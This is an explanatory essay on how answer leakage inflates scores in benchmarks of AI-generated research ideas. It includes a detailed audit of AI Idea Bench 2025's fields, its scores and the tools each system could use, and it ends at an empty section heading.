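# Answer leakage in benchmarks of AI-generated research ideas: finding it, preventing it and measuring its effect on scores

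## How idea benchmarks work and where the answer can get in

A research-idea benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system proposes new research. The system is usually a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text, sometimes with a search engine and other tools attached. For each task, it receives a topic, a problem or a set of earlier papers and returns one or more proposals, each typically with a motivation, a method and a plan for testing it. A person or another language model then grades the proposals.

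Many builders of idea benchmarks start from an existing paper. They hide the paper, describe the problem it addresses, and check whether the system proposes a similar idea. The hidden paper is called the target paper, and grading a proposal by its similarity to the target's idea is called target recovery. This design works only if the idea stays hidden, because a leak raises the score without making the system any better at coming up with ideas.

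### Why builders want an answer key

A computer can check a proof or run a program against test cases, but research plans have no single right answer to compare with, as Wang, Lu and colleagues point out in *PaperGym* (2026), and judging their quality takes an expert. Experts also disagree a good deal. In a study by Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, more than a hundred researchers in natural language processing wrote ideas and reviewed them blind. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the study's reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%, and that the LLM that ranked ideas agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time.

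Newer studies report correlations, which look a little better. Two experts who scored 50 proposals for *IdeaScientist* (2026) correlated at 0.56, and three who scored 72 ideas for *InsightPro* (2026) correlated at 0.57. Squaring these figures shows that one expert's scores account for about a third of the variation in another's. The best LLM judges now match this level of agreement. The top three in *IdeaScientist* correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59. In *InsightPro*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 0.59 and fell short of the experts' agreement with each other only on soundness.

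Agreement was weaker in a much larger survey, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which asked scientists to rate hypotheses that LLMs had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own preprints. No LLM judge correlated above 0.35 with the 25,139 sets of ratings on any dimension. The judges were older models, and *InsightPro* also reports that agreement rises with the strength of the judge, so model age probably explains some of the gap. How much is unclear, and 72 ideas are too few to settle the question. Judges can also be biased even when their ratings correlate fairly well with those of humans. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that LLM judges rated machine-written research questions as more novel than the questions real authors had pursued, while human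 experts preferred the authors' questions.

Published papers look attractive as a source of reference answers. There are millions of them, each sets out both a problem and a solution, and comparing a proposal with a known solution seems easier than judging the proposal on its own. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Idea Bench 2025*, give similar reasons for using a reference answer. They doubt that LLMs can judge novelty or feasibility without one, and expert review costs more as the number of ideas grows.

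### From paper to score

After picking a target paper, a benchmark builder needs a task description and scoring text, which is any text the judge will grade against. In PaperGym, for example, a language model sorts the paper's contents into research goal, background, method and experimental design. The task description draws only on the goal and background. The scoring text is a reference answer taken from the method and experimental design, together with ten yes-or-no criteria. Other builders' scoring text is the target paper's abstract or a summary of its motivation and method.

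Then the builder collects prior papers, so that the system starts with roughly what the authors had read. In *Reconstruction*, Chen, Fei and colleagues (2026) gave the models only prior papers, with no description of the problem. For each of 643 target papers in six fields, they took the bibliography and kept only the entries dated before the target. The models received the titles and abstracts of these entries under anonymous labels.

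The visible input is everything the generating system may see for one item, and the hidden fields are the parts of the record it must not see. When several systems compete, the builder also needs an input contract, which is a written and enforced rule about which fields, documents and tools all of them may use.

The system then writes its proposals, and the judge grades them. In *Reconstruction*, each model writes five hypotheses, and a judge model, given the target paper's title and abstract, marks each one as a match or not. For single models, 3.4% to 15.0% of hypotheses matched, depending on the model and the field. The result depends heavily on how matches are counted. Under a panel of three judges, 14.6% of hypotheses from the best single model in each field matched, but at least one of the five hypotheses matched on 55.1% of papers. Other benchmark builders count how many criteria a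 proposal meets, or grade its similarity to the target on a scale, such as the 0 to 5 scale in AI Idea Bench.

An answer key narrows the judge's task, but the judge still has to decide what counts as a match. Chen and colleagues found that, on the strongest hypotheses, Claude and GPT models were consistently more likely to declare a match than Kimi and GLM models. They have not yet reported how well the match labels agree with human labels.

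### Recovering a target and judging an idea

Open-ended judging uses no answer key. The judge rates novelty, feasibility or general quality directly, or picks the better of two proposals, and the benchmark may have no target paper at all. Si, Yang and Hashimoto's study worked this way, and its reviewers rated AI proposals as more novel than human ones, with no significant difference in feasibility. In *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, a survey with a search cutoff of May 2026, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compare that study with AI Idea Bench, which measures closeness to a published paper. They argue that topic fit, recovery of a published idea and expert-judged novelty each compare the proposal with a different thing, though all are reported as "ideation" scores.

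The survey also ranks the claims an evaluation can support, from lowest to highest: surface plausibility, task correctness under stated inputs and checks, competence visible in the process, performance calibrated against human judgment or usefulness, and scientific contribution. Most of the work it classifies is at the level of task correctness, and it treats scientific contribution as a direction for future evaluation. A target-recovery score also belongs at the level of task correctness. It can show that a system, given certain material, reached a conclusion that researchers also reached and published. Chen and colleagues similarly describe their benchmark as a stress test of how well models understand literature, and say that evaluating the generation of new ideas needs other measures.

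A low recovery score is harder to interpret. The same earlier papers can support many good questions, as Sinhahajari and colleagues stress about their own reference questions, so an idea that misses the target may be bad or merely different. The choice of target can also change which idea scores higher. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ideas about answering questions over long documents. A free-form judge preferred one, while comparison with a later paper favoured the other. Using a different later paper as the key reversed the result of that comparison. This is a single case, chosen to make an argument.

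Open-ended judging can give credit to an idea that differs from the answer key, but it again relies on a noisy judge. The benchmark in *What Proves You Wrong* has no answer key and requires each proposal to name the result that would refute it. Even so, the judge failed to pick the same winner in 250 of 1,200 comparisons when the two proposals swapped positions. A high rating also doesn't show that an idea would work. Zhang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which agents had to implement their methods in research competitions, where the correlation between rated novelty and measured effectiveness was −0.06.

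An average of scores from the two types of benchmark has no clear meaning. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* (2026) reports 7.69 on AI Idea Bench and 7.12 on LiveIdeaBench, where systems start from keywords and no target paper exists. It then averages the two to get 7.41. Matched computing budgets make the comparison with the main rival systems fairer, but they don't make the average easier to interpret.

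Leakage still matters under open-ended judging when the task is derived from a paper. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and probable but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. A hypothesis leaked from the paper would therefore probably score higher on three ratings and lower on one. To prevent leakage, Bao and colleagues discarded any puzzle or background text with sentences too similar to the authors' hypotheses.

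### What counts as leakage

The term "leakage" comes from machine learning. In *On Leakage in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Sasse, Nicolaisen-Sobesky and colleagues (2023) define it broadly as inappropriate use of data that distorts the estimate of how a model will perform on new cases or produces a model that can't be deployed. The variety closest to idea benchmarks is what they call feature-to-target leakage. In its simplest form, someone constructs the quantity to be predicted from the same features the model receives. For example, if a researcher groups data with a clustering algorithm and then trains a model to predict the groups from the same data, the model only has to reverse-engineer the clustering.

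Feature-to-target leakage also occurs when a model learns from information that will be missing in real use. Their example is a program for diagnosing disease from medical images. Radiologists label each training image as diseased or healthy and note the size and location of any abnormality. A model that receives these notes along with the images will do very well in validation but will be useless in a clinic, where the notes exist only after an expert has made the diagnosis.

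A task description that someone wrote after reading the target paper can leak the answer, as the notes did for the diagnostic program. In an idea benchmark, leakage is information that the system would not have had when the work began, before anyone had the idea. The problem is worse for idea benchmarks because their scores may never be checked without the leaked information, whereas the diagnostic program visibly fails in the clinic, where it doesn't have the notes.

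A little notation helps. Write *x* for the visible input, *h* for the hidden text, *t* for whatever the system's tools return, and *k* for what a well-read researcher would have known at the start. The generator sees *x* and *t*. The judge sees *x*, the proposal and *h*. Leakage is whatever *x* and *t* reveal about *h* beyond what *k* reveals already. In information theory this is the conditional mutual information

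I(*h*; *x*, *t* | *k*),

which is zero when a person who knows *k* learns nothing more about *h* from reading *x* and *t*. An idea that anyone could have predicted from the earlier literature involves no leakage under this definition, however easily a system finds it. Nobody can calculate the quantity for a real item, since *k* describes an imaginary person. The formula does show where disputes will arise, because two builders who disagree about *k* will disagree about whether the same sentence leaks.

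Leakage in this sense means that a system has access to the answer, even if it doesn't use it. Its effect on the score is a separate quantity, inflation, which is the part of the score that disappears when one removes the leaked information and holds everything else fixed.

### Four routes

The answer can reach a system through the task description, literature and search, the scoring text and annotations, or the model's memory.

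- Task description: in the experiments of *Graph2Idea* (2026), every compared method receives the target paper's title and abstract, which would give away much of the answer if the judge graded by target recovery.
- Literature and search: a search engine without a date limit can return the target paper or a later paper that summarises it, and for this reason Ding, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *INSPIRE*, a benchmark for literature search, restrict the search to papers from more than three months before the target first appeared.
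- Scoring text and annotations: a public dataset may store a summary of the target's method in the same record as its topic, so that a program which loads the whole record hands both to the generator.
- Recall: Bao and colleagues left the preprint server arXiv out of their survey partly because LLM developers routinely train on its full text, and a model could reproduce the authors' hypotheses from memory.

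In recall, the answer comes from the model's weights, not through *x* or *t*. This still counts as leakage because a researcher starting the project had not read the finished paper. Benchmark builders have the least control over this route. The safeguards in *Reconstruction* keep the target out of the prompt, but Chen and colleagues state that these do not limit what a model has already stored.

### The problem is part of the idea

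Builders can close some of these routes with careful engineering. Leakage through the task description is harder to prevent, because a useful description has to say something about the problem, and choosing the right problem is part of having the idea. Sinhahajari and colleagues distinguish three things that researchers often conflate: a gap is something missing from the literature, a research question makes that gap possible to investigate, and an idea is a proposed way of answering the question. A good question comes before a good idea, they argue, and most benchmarks supply the topic or the question.

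Even a careful description of a problem can point towards its solution. For *INSPIRE*, Ding and colleagues had a language model write a brief for each target paper and instructed it to leave out the paper's name, mechanism and results. A second model, without tools, then tried to identify the paper. One development example was about reconstructing images from a camera that records many wavelengths in a single shot. The second model could not name the paper, but it inferred that the solution probably used Mamba or another state-space model, a type of neural network for processing long sequences.

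Drawing the question and the grading criteria from different parts of a paper helps prevent the cruder leaks. Wang and colleagues asked a language model which criteria it could infer from the question alone. The share it could infer, called criterion leakage, was 3.73% for PaperGym, compared with 31.29% and 34.10% for two versions of an earlier dataset, ResearchPlanGen. But a PaperGym question still includes the research goal that the target paper's authors chose, and criterion leakage does not measure whether that gives away part of the answer. Whether including the goal counts as a leak depends on *k*, that is, whether the imaginary researcher has already settled on the problem.

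*Reconstruction* leaves out the description, but the references can still give away the answer because researchers choose them with their own idea in mind. A bare topic gives away less, but a system given only a topic can propose excellent work on a neighbouring problem and score nothing for it under target recovery.

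## Listing every field: a worked audit of AI Idea Bench 2025

Systems tested on AI Idea Bench 2025 receive earlier papers and a one-sentence topic, but a language model wrote that sentence after reading the target paper. Short descriptions of a benchmark rarely make clear what the generating system sees. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (2026), a survey of how people and AI agents work together on research, describes this benchmark's task as generating ideas "using target and inspiration papers", which, taken literally, would give each system the answer.

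The auditor lists every field in the benchmark and records where it comes from, who sees it and which scores use it. If a system can see a field that is also used for scoring, it can earn marks by repeating that field. A visible field may also include some hidden text if its writer had read that text. The record of a field's source should therefore include everything the writer read, which for a language model means the whole prompt.

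### From target paper to record

Qiu and colleagues took 3,495 target papers from eight AI conferences, mostly from 2024. At the machine learning and computer vision conferences they kept only papers that the organisers had singled out, such as oral presentations and the top 2% at one conference. For each target, the language model DeepSeek V3 counted how often the authors cited each reference and listed the ten cited most often. Two experienced researchers then picked five of the ten as inspiration papers.

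A language model also summarised each target as a topic, a motivation and a method, with the method split into its designs. The method summary serves as the experimental plan in scoring. A second prompt shortened the topic. In the example Qiu and colleagues give the model, a sentence about a new loss function for reconstructing faces becomes "3D face reconstruction". Another prompt summarised the inspiration papers, including their background, contribution, limitations and experimental steps.

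The prompt for shortening the topic includes the target's motivation, so the model writes a visible field with hidden text in its input. This may be harmless, or even help the model recognise what to cut. The prompt for summarising inspiration papers includes the target's topic and asks for material relevant to it, so the systems get literature that a model has already filtered for relevance to the target.

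| Field | Source | Generator sees it | Judge sees it | Use in scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target's title and full text | Conference paper | Not supplied, but a search might return it | No | Only through the extracted fields |
| Topic | Model's summary of the target, shortened with the motivation in view | Yes | Yes | Topic matching, head-to-head comparison, keywords for the novelty search |
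| Five inspiration papers and their summaries | The target's most-cited references; summaries keep what is relevant to the topic | Yes | Some, as wrong answers | Multiple-choice test |
| Motivation | Model's summary of the target | No | Yes | Idea matching, multiple-choice test |
| Experimental plan | Model's summary of the target's method | No | Yes | Idea matching, multiple-choice test |
| Datasets, metrics and the problem each design solves | Model's summary of the target | No | Not specified | Not specified |
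| Search results | Semantic Scholar or a local database | Depends on the system | No | None; novelty and feasibility use separate searches |

The topic is the only field extracted from the target paper that the generator receives, and it is also scored. On the project page, Qiu and colleagues likewise describe generating ideas from the inspiration papers "in combination with the topic of the target paper".

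The table is based on the published description, which the released data may not match. Anyone running the benchmark should therefore open a downloaded record, list its fields, and check which ones the loading code puts into the generator's prompt. The check should include the fields without a specified use, because a list of datasets and metrics can reveal a good deal about a plan.

### The MuseChat item

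The target paper's title is "MuseChat A Conversational Music Recommendation System for Videos". The topic given to the systems is "a conversational music recommendation system for videos", which is the title without the name "MuseChat".

According to the hidden motivation, current systems match music to the video but often ignore what the user likes. MuseChat adds a dialogue so it can personalize and explain its recommendations. A system being tested could write much of this from the topic alone.

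| Part of the hidden motivation | What the topic gives away |
|---|---|
| Current systems focus on whether the music suits the video | The task, from which the focus on content is an easy guess |
| They often ignore user preferences | Most of it, since preferences are an obvious reason to talk with the user |
| Users interact with the system through dialogue | All of it, in the word "conversational" |
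| Recommendations become personal | Most of it, as a natural benefit of dialogue |
| The system explains its recommendations | Little, though it is a plausible extra feature |
| The name MuseChat | Nothing |

The conversational part probably did not come from the inspiration papers. Judging by their titles, they cover video classification, an audio model, and learning representations of images and other data, and none is about recommendation or dialogue. Yet AI-Researcher proposed refining a user's impressions of music through dialogue, and SciPIP combined the mood of the video with what the user says. AI-Scientist's motivation was that current systems fail to adapt to user preferences, which is close to the hidden text. These elements came from the topic unless the systems got them from search or memory.

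The topic leaks little to someone who has already decided to build a conversational recommender, because little in the motivation would surprise them. It leaks more to someone who only wants better music for videos, because adding a conversation is a large part of the idea. The topic contains little about how to build such a system, so it should help much less with the experimental plan.

Other topics reveal less of the paper's contribution. Buffer of Thoughts, a method that stores reusable templates from problems a language model has solved, has the topic "enhancing reasoning in large language models", which would fit a great many papers. Given this topic, AI-Researcher proposed making a model reason from several perspectives and reconcile them, which is on topic but does not involve stored templates. An average over the benchmark mixes items like this with items like MuseChat, so an auditor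 could sort a sample of topics by how much of the contribution they state and report scores separately for each group.

The inspiration papers can also hint at the method. OpenESS, another published example, labels the objects in recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness instead of taking full pictures. Three of its five inspiration papers are about event cameras, and a fourth is about linking images with text. The fifth compares methods for dividing an image into superpixels, small patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The hidden plan uses superpixels to transfer knowledge from ordinary images to event data. None of the four systems' published proposals for this item uses superpixels, so the clue apparently didn't raise any scores.

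Reading individual records can also turn up errors. The published reference plan for OpenESS, an event-camera paper, lists three designs, the third of which retrieves "thought-templates" for reasoning problems. The same design appears word for word under Buffer of Thoughts, where it belongs. This may be a copying error in the appendix, but if it is also in the dataset, even a perfect proposal for OpenESS would fail to match the answer key.

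### The three scores that use the target

A system writes *n* ideas, *i*₁ to *i*ₙ, for each target, and Qiu and colleagues set *n* = 2. Let *F*(*a*, *b*) be the judge's rating of how well *a* matches *b*. The judge is DeepSeek V3, and the three scores for one target are:

- Topic matching: the largest of *F*(*i*₁, topic), …, *F*(*i*ₙ, topic).
- Idea matching: the largest of *F*(*i*₁, target's idea), …, *F*(*i*ₙ, target's idea), where the target's idea is its motivation and experimental plan.
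- Multiple choice: 1 if the judge matches at least one of the *n* ideas to the target when offered four options, and 0 otherwise.

In practice the judge scores motivations and plans separately. The formulas for the two matching scores give a range of 0 to 5, but the judge's instructions use a scale of 1 to 5. A score of 2 is therefore a quarter of the way up that scale rather than two-fifths. The table gives the reported averages. SciPIP has no plan scores because it does not produce detailed plans.

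| Score | AI-Scientist | AI-Researcher | VirSci | SciPIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic matching, motivations | 5.0 | 4.994 | 4.974 | 4.986 |
| Topic matching, plans | 5.0 | 4.995 | 4.983 | – |
| Idea matching, motivations | 3.591 | 2.807 | 2.937 | 2.437 |
| Idea matching, plans | 2.734 | 2.024 | 2.123 | – |
| Multiple choice, motivations | 0.611 | 0.566 | 0.509 | 0.595 |
| Multiple choice, plans | 0.378 | 0.446 | 0.461 | – |

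#### Topic matching

Topic matching compares a proposal with text the system received as input. A high score shows that the system stayed on the subject, which is worth checking. But every average is between 4.97 and 5.0, so the score can't separate good systems from bad ones.

Scores can fall below the ceiling, because the judge must also consider whether the motivation explains a research gap and whether the experiments suit the question. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FlowPIE*, reused the benchmark with GPT-5-mini as the judge and reported scores of 4.18 to 4.64 for motivations and about 3.6 to 3.8 for plans. They also changed the model that generated the ideas and some of the systems tested, so the stricter judge may not explain the whole drop.

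#### Idea matching

Idea matching is the benchmark's most direct measure of target recovery. The judge's instructions give a 3 to a motivation that shares the target's problem domain but takes a different approach. A system could therefore score 3 just by staying on topic. Yet three of the four systems averaged below 3 despite nearly perfect topic scores, so the judge seems to have been stricter than its instructions suggest.

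Motivations scored about 0.8 points higher than plans for each of the three systems that produced both. Leakage would produce such a gap if the topic revealed more of the motivation than of the plan. But plans also contain more details that can differ, so the gap would probably exist without any leakage.

Scoring a system by its best idea rewards it for writing more ideas. Suppose each idea is equally likely to score 2, 3 or 4, independently of the others. The average score stays at 3 however many ideas the system writes, but the expected best score is 3.44 with two ideas, 3.67 with three and 3.86 with five. The gain is smaller for real ideas because those from one system tend to resemble each other. A comparison between systems still needs the same number of ideas from each, as Qiu and colleagues required.

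#### Multiple choice

In the multiple-choice test, the judge receives one generated idea and four options, and picks the option closest to the idea. One option is the target. Two more come from the inspiration papers closest to the target, and the last is the paper most similar to the benchmark's targets overall. Qiu and colleagues included inspiration papers to test whether a system can produce ideas that go beyond its input.

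A judge that guessed uniformly would miss the target with probability 3/4 for each idea. If the guesses are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is

1 − (3/4)ⁿ.

For two ideas, this gives a guessing level of 0.4375. The reported motivation scores, 0.509 to 0.611, are higher, but by a smaller margin than a reader who assumes 25% would expect. The plan scores range from 0.378 to 0.461, so some are below the guessing level and some are above it. With five ideas per system, guessing would give 0.763, which is higher than any score in the table.

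Working backwards from the formula, and still assuming independence, a score of 0.611 means that the judge matched about 38% of individual ideas to the target, and a score of 0.378 means about 21%. If a system's two ideas are so alike that the judge always treats them the same way, the second adds no further chance of a match, and the guessing level falls to 0.25. The true comparison lies between these two cases, and reporting the success rate for single ideas would remove this uncertainty.

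These guessing levels are calculated rather than measured, and a real judge's choices depend on what the options contain. In the MuseChat item, a proposal about conversational recommendation should be easy to match if the wrong options are about audio models and video classification. The choice is harder for Buffer of Thoughts, because its inspiration papers are also about improving reasoning in language models.

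Resemblance to the inspiration papers can push a score below the guessing level, as seems to have happened with AI-Scientist's plans. If the average covers all 3,495 items, its standard error is less than 0.01, so the score of 0.378 is too far below the guessing level of 0.4375 to be sampling error. In the OpenESS example, AI-Scientist's plan adopts a data format from one of the inspiration papers and uses another as a baseline. A judge looking for the closest plan could reasonably choose one of those papers. Yet AI-Scientist also had the highest idea-matching score for plans. Both tests are meant to measure closeness to the same target, but they rank different systems first.

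### Scores that do not use the target

Qiu and colleagues also had the judge compare the systems' proposals head to head, without an answer key. AI-Researcher won with 29,345 points, followed by VirSci with 23,787, AI-Scientist with 19,195 and SciPIP with 11,553. AI-Scientist came third here, although it had come first at matching the target's idea. Qiu and colleagues attribute its close matches to how it ranks the supplied papers by relevance to the topic. If they are right, idea matching partly rewards making good use of the topic, a sentence derived from the answer.

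The novelty score relies on the topic as well. A program extracts keywords from the topic, searches for papers, and divides them into those from before and after October 3, 2023. The score is

(1 + *c*) × *q* / (1 + *d*),

where *c* is the proposal's distance from the newer papers, *d* its distance from the older ones, and *q* the citation count of the newer ones. As printed, the formula lowers the novelty of a proposal that is further from older work, which is the reverse of what one would expect. The four systems' scores for motivations differ by less than 1%, from 24.873 to 25.055. One possible reason is that the citation count depends mostly on the topic, which is the same for every system. The newer papers may also include the target itself, so even this score is not fully independent of it.

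To score feasibility, the benchmark looks up papers related to each component of a proposal and gives higher scores to proposals whose components have well-cited precedents. This score uses no hidden field. AI-Researcher scored highest on overall feasibility and AI-Scientist on feasibility per experimental step.

### What each system could look up

All four systems ran on the same version of OpenAI's GPT-4o but had different access to literature. Qiu and colleagues ran the original code of three of them on the inspiration papers. They changed the fourth, VirSci, to use the target's topic instead of choosing its own.

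- AI-Scientist searches Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers, and puts selected results into the prompt that generates the idea.
- SciPIP also uses Semantic Scholar and combines the results with the supplied papers to write a new research background.
- AI-Researcher uses Semantic Scholar only to check whether an idea is new.
- VirSci relies on a stored local database that does not update.

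A live search could plausibly have returned the target. Most of the target papers were public by November 2024, when the GPT-4o version came out. A search for conversational music recommendation for videos would be a natural way to find MuseChat. Qiu and colleagues describe no date limit on these searches and no rule for removing the target from the results. They also don't report how often a target turned up, so retrieval leakage here is possible but unmeasured.

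The effect would differ between systems. AI-Scientist or SciPIP could read the target before writing a proposal. If AI-Researcher found the target during its novelty check, it might reject an idea for being too close, which would lower its recovery score. VirSci could find the target only if its database contained it.

The results don't show a simple advantage for systems with search results in the prompt. AI-Scientist had the highest idea-matching score for motivations and SciPIP the lowest. The systems differ in many other ways, though, so these averages can't rule out an effect of the search results. With saved search logs, an auditor could test for one directly by looking for each target's title in the results and comparing scores with and without it.

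### What the safeguards cover

The date cutoff is the strongest safeguard in the benchmark. All four systems used the same version of GPT-4o, whose training data ends on October 3, 2023, so the same cutoff applied to each. Qiu and colleagues excluded targets that had appeared as preprints before that date. They were careful to check preprints, since a paper at a 2024 conference may have been online long before then.

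Qiu and colleagues conclude that using papers published after the model's cutoff eliminates the risk of knowledge leakage. That is reasonable for recall by that version of GPT-4o, but the protection weakens as newer models train on later papers. A date cutoff also doesn't prevent leakage through a topic derived from the target paper, or stop a search engine from returning a newer paper.

Removing method names also makes the judge less likely to reward a shared name instead of a shared idea. However, the instruction to remove names covers only the description of the method, and the published motivations still mention MuseChat, OpenESS and Buffer of Thoughts by name or abbreviation. Generators are not supposed to see these motivations, so the names do little harm while the fields stay hidden. If a system with search access did see a motivation, it could easily find the paper by searching for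 the name.

Shortening the topic may be the most useful protection against leakage through the task description. It works when the contribution is a technique that a model can cut from the sentence, as in the face-reconstruction example. But MuseChat's contribution is a new kind of system, which the shortened topic still names.

### Repeating the audit after changes

Other researchers have reused the 3,495 papers with different inputs and scores, so the original table may not describe their experiments. *Evolving Idea Graphs with Learnable Edits-and-Commits for Multi-Agent Scientific Ideation* bars hidden target fields but treats the topic as safe. In *MindFlow*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) supply the topic and summaries of related work, including technical details. They extracted the target ideas again, in the same format as their system's proposals, and split the papers 70–30 into training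 and validation sets. An audit of this version needs new rows for the extracted fields and a column showing which fields are available during training.

In *FlowPIE*, Wang and colleagues replaced the literature with 16,050 US patents from October to December 2025, all newer than the target papers. Most similarity scores between the patents and the targets were below 0.3, and none were near their threshold of 0.65 for duplicates. This makes near-copies unlikely, but a long patent about something else could still contain one crucial idea from a target.

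Wang and colleagues also describe the multiple-choice test differently. In their account, the system's idea is one of the four options and succeeds if the judge picks it as the best. That would measure whether the idea beats existing papers, not whether it resembles the target. Their score of 0.780 for motivations is therefore not directly comparable with AI-Scientist's 0.611, and the guessing calculation for the original test doesn't apply to the test they describe.

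Lin, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SciDER*, report idea matching under the heading "Quality", which obscures that the score measures similarity to a particular paper. They say that the results for the older systems come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the rows for SciPIP and VirSci match the original GPT-4o results within rounding error, so the table seems to compare systems running on different models. The row for AI-Researcher cites a different system with the same name.

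Some of the idea-matching scores in Lin and colleagues' table are much higher than the original ones. For motivations, InternAgent-1.5 scores 4.62 and OpenSciDER 4.45, compared with AI-Scientist's original 3.591. SciDER's idea generator searches three scholarly databases, and Lin and colleagues mention no date limit on those searches. Better ideas, memory of the targets and search results could all have contributed to the higher scores. Separating these effects would require each model's training cutoff and a record of what each search returned.

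## Writing a task description that does not contain the solution, and checking it

The writer of a task description nearly always knows the answer, because a benchmark builder starts from the finished target paper. Its authors wrote the introduction after they had found their solution, and they described the problem in a way that leads up to it. If the builder only deletes the method's name, the description still leads up to that solution.

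Suppose a paper is about predicting floods on rivers that have no gauge to record the water level. Its authors train a model on rivers with gauges and give more weight to those whose soil, slope and vegetation resemble the river they want to predict. A description of the problem could give this idea away by

- naming the mechanism, as in "similarity-weighted training for rivers without gauges";
- offering a diagnosis with one obvious remedy, such as "existing models treat every river in the training data as equally informative"; or
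- dividing the problem into the same parts as the solution, as in "a system must estimate how alike two rivers are and decide how much each should count in training".

A search for forbidden terms would catch the named mechanism but miss the other two descriptions, which contain no technical terms. Either of those descriptions would still give a reader most of the solution.

Real task descriptions can leak the solution too. A case study in *IdeaScientist* is about training a language model to reason. The model makes several attempts at each practice question, a program marks them right or wrong, and the challenge is to spend a limited number of attempts well. According to the problem statement, this means deciding which questions receive extra attempts and how the attempts at those questions contribute to training. The target paper's method, CoDaPO, gives the most valuable questions extra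 attempts and more weight in training.

CoDaPO values a question by how often the model gets it wrong and by the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. The problem statement lists both among the inputs, perhaps only because the standard training algorithm needs them. Still, a reader learns which two decisions to make and which data to use, and only has to find the rule that connects them.

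### What SciMON took from its targets

*SCIMON* (Wang, Downey and colleagues, 2024), one of the earlier systems for generating ideas in full sentences, took each task description from the target paper's own abstract. The team collected 67,408 papers on language processing and ran a classifier over the abstracts. Sentences labelled as background became the description, and the remaining sentences served as the reference answer.

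An item could also include a seed term, a phrase from the reference answer that the idea should focus on. One reference answer used "function preserved model expansion" to make knowledge acquisition more efficient. The system received "knowledge acquisition" as its seed and had to supply a method. In other items, the seed was the thing used, typically a method, and the system had to say what it was for. These items make up 2,623 of the 5,309 in the test set, so in about half the test set the input contains part of the solution by design.

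SciMON could also look up "inspirations" from earlier work, using three sources. One was the target paper's reference list, and the team acknowledged that using it assumes more about what the user can provide. The other two, related problems in the training set and a network of methods and tasks, came from other papers, although SciMON searched them with the background and the seed.

The team saw that some backgrounds made the answer trivial to infer, so they selected a cleaner test set. They kept the 10% of test pairs whose background and answer were least similar. Annotators then removed the remaining trivial overlaps, along with items that had irrelevant backgrounds or unexplained terms. Only 194 items remained, under 4% of the original test set. But the similarity filter compared the answer only with the background sentences, so it left the seed term in place. It also measures only how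 alike two texts are, so it can miss a background that describes a problem in a way that gives away the solution in different words.

### Limiting what the writer reads

Newer benchmarks have a language model write the description. They differ mainly in how much of the target that model reads first.

In PaperGym, Wang and colleagues base the question only on the source paper's goal and background. A language model goes through the paper section by section, extracts what it finds about the goal, background, method and experiments, and merges the extracts into one summary per category. The question writer sees only the goal and background summaries.

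Withholding the method from the writer of the task description is a better safeguard than showing it and asking the writer not to reveal it. But the separation is weaker than Wang and colleagues suggest. They describe the question and answer as coming from disjoint sections of the paper, yet they prompt the model to look for all four categories in every section. An introduction can therefore supply material for both, and the separation depends on the model sorting each statement correctly. The background summary must also identify the specific problems that the paper aims to solve, which its authors described when they already knew their solution. Wang and colleagues tell the summarising model to leave out the new method, which should remove a named mechanism, but a description of the problem that points to the solution can remain.

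Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchStudio-Idea*, give the writer much less to read. They took 100 papers selected for oral presentation at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, and had each title rewritten without using the abstract. The rewrite keeps the object of study and the task but drops the method. For example, a title that names a mechanism for making generated video obey physics becomes "a novel ML research idea about physical realism in text-to-video models".

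Such a seed cannot contain a diagnosis taken from the abstract, because its writer has not seen the abstract. The title can still reveal the solution when the contribution is a new kind of system, as the MuseChat topic showed. Zhao and colleagues screened their seeds for leakage but do not describe the screening or report how many seeds failed it.

For INSPIRE, Ding and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.8 the target paper's title and up to 1,800 characters of its abstract, enough to include most abstracts in full. They instruct the model to describe the problem as it stood before any solution existed, covering the motivation, the limitations of earlier approaches and the properties a solution should have. The description must leave out the target's name, mechanism and results. The model writes a detailed brief, averaging about 180 words, and a terse one of about 103.

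The list of desired properties is the part of a task description most likely to leak the solution. Authors tend to ask for the properties that their own method has, and a writer working from their abstract will probably do the same. For example, requiring a method to be fast, interpretable and usable without labelled data rules out most of the alternatives.

### Criterion leakage in PaperGym

Wang and colleagues measured criterion leakage by giving a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, each question with all its criteria and asking whether a reader could infer each criterion directly from the question alone. They ran the same test on data from other groups.

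| Dataset | Criteria inferable from the question |
|---|---|
| PaperGym-20k, the training set | 3.73% |
| PaperGym-Innov, a test of methods | 4.71% |
| PaperGym-Design, a test of experimental plans | 4.97% |
| HealthBench | 11.90% |
| RubricHub Science | 17.39% |
| ResearchQA | 19.22% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ML | 31.29% |
| ResearchPlanGen-ArXiv | 34.10% |

ResearchPlanGen is the closest comparison, because Shashwat Goel and colleagues also built it by extracting research goals and grading criteria from papers. Wang and colleagues attribute high rates to pipelines that often draw the question and the criteria from the same content, so that a system can earn marks by paraphrasing the question. Other datasets are looser comparisons, such as ResearchQA, which takes its questions and criteria from survey articles. Some overlap is harmless in that kind of dataset, because a question about a drug's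 side effects should lead to criteria about side effects.

With ten criteria per question, a rate of 3.73% means about three inferable criteria in every eight questions. The rate for PaperGym-Design is slightly higher, although for this set Wang and colleagues also told the model writing the criteria to reject any that a reader of the task could predict. Questions in this set deliberately describe the target's method and ask for an experiment to test it, and the added detail may have cancelled out the effect of the instruction.

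#### How far to trust the rates

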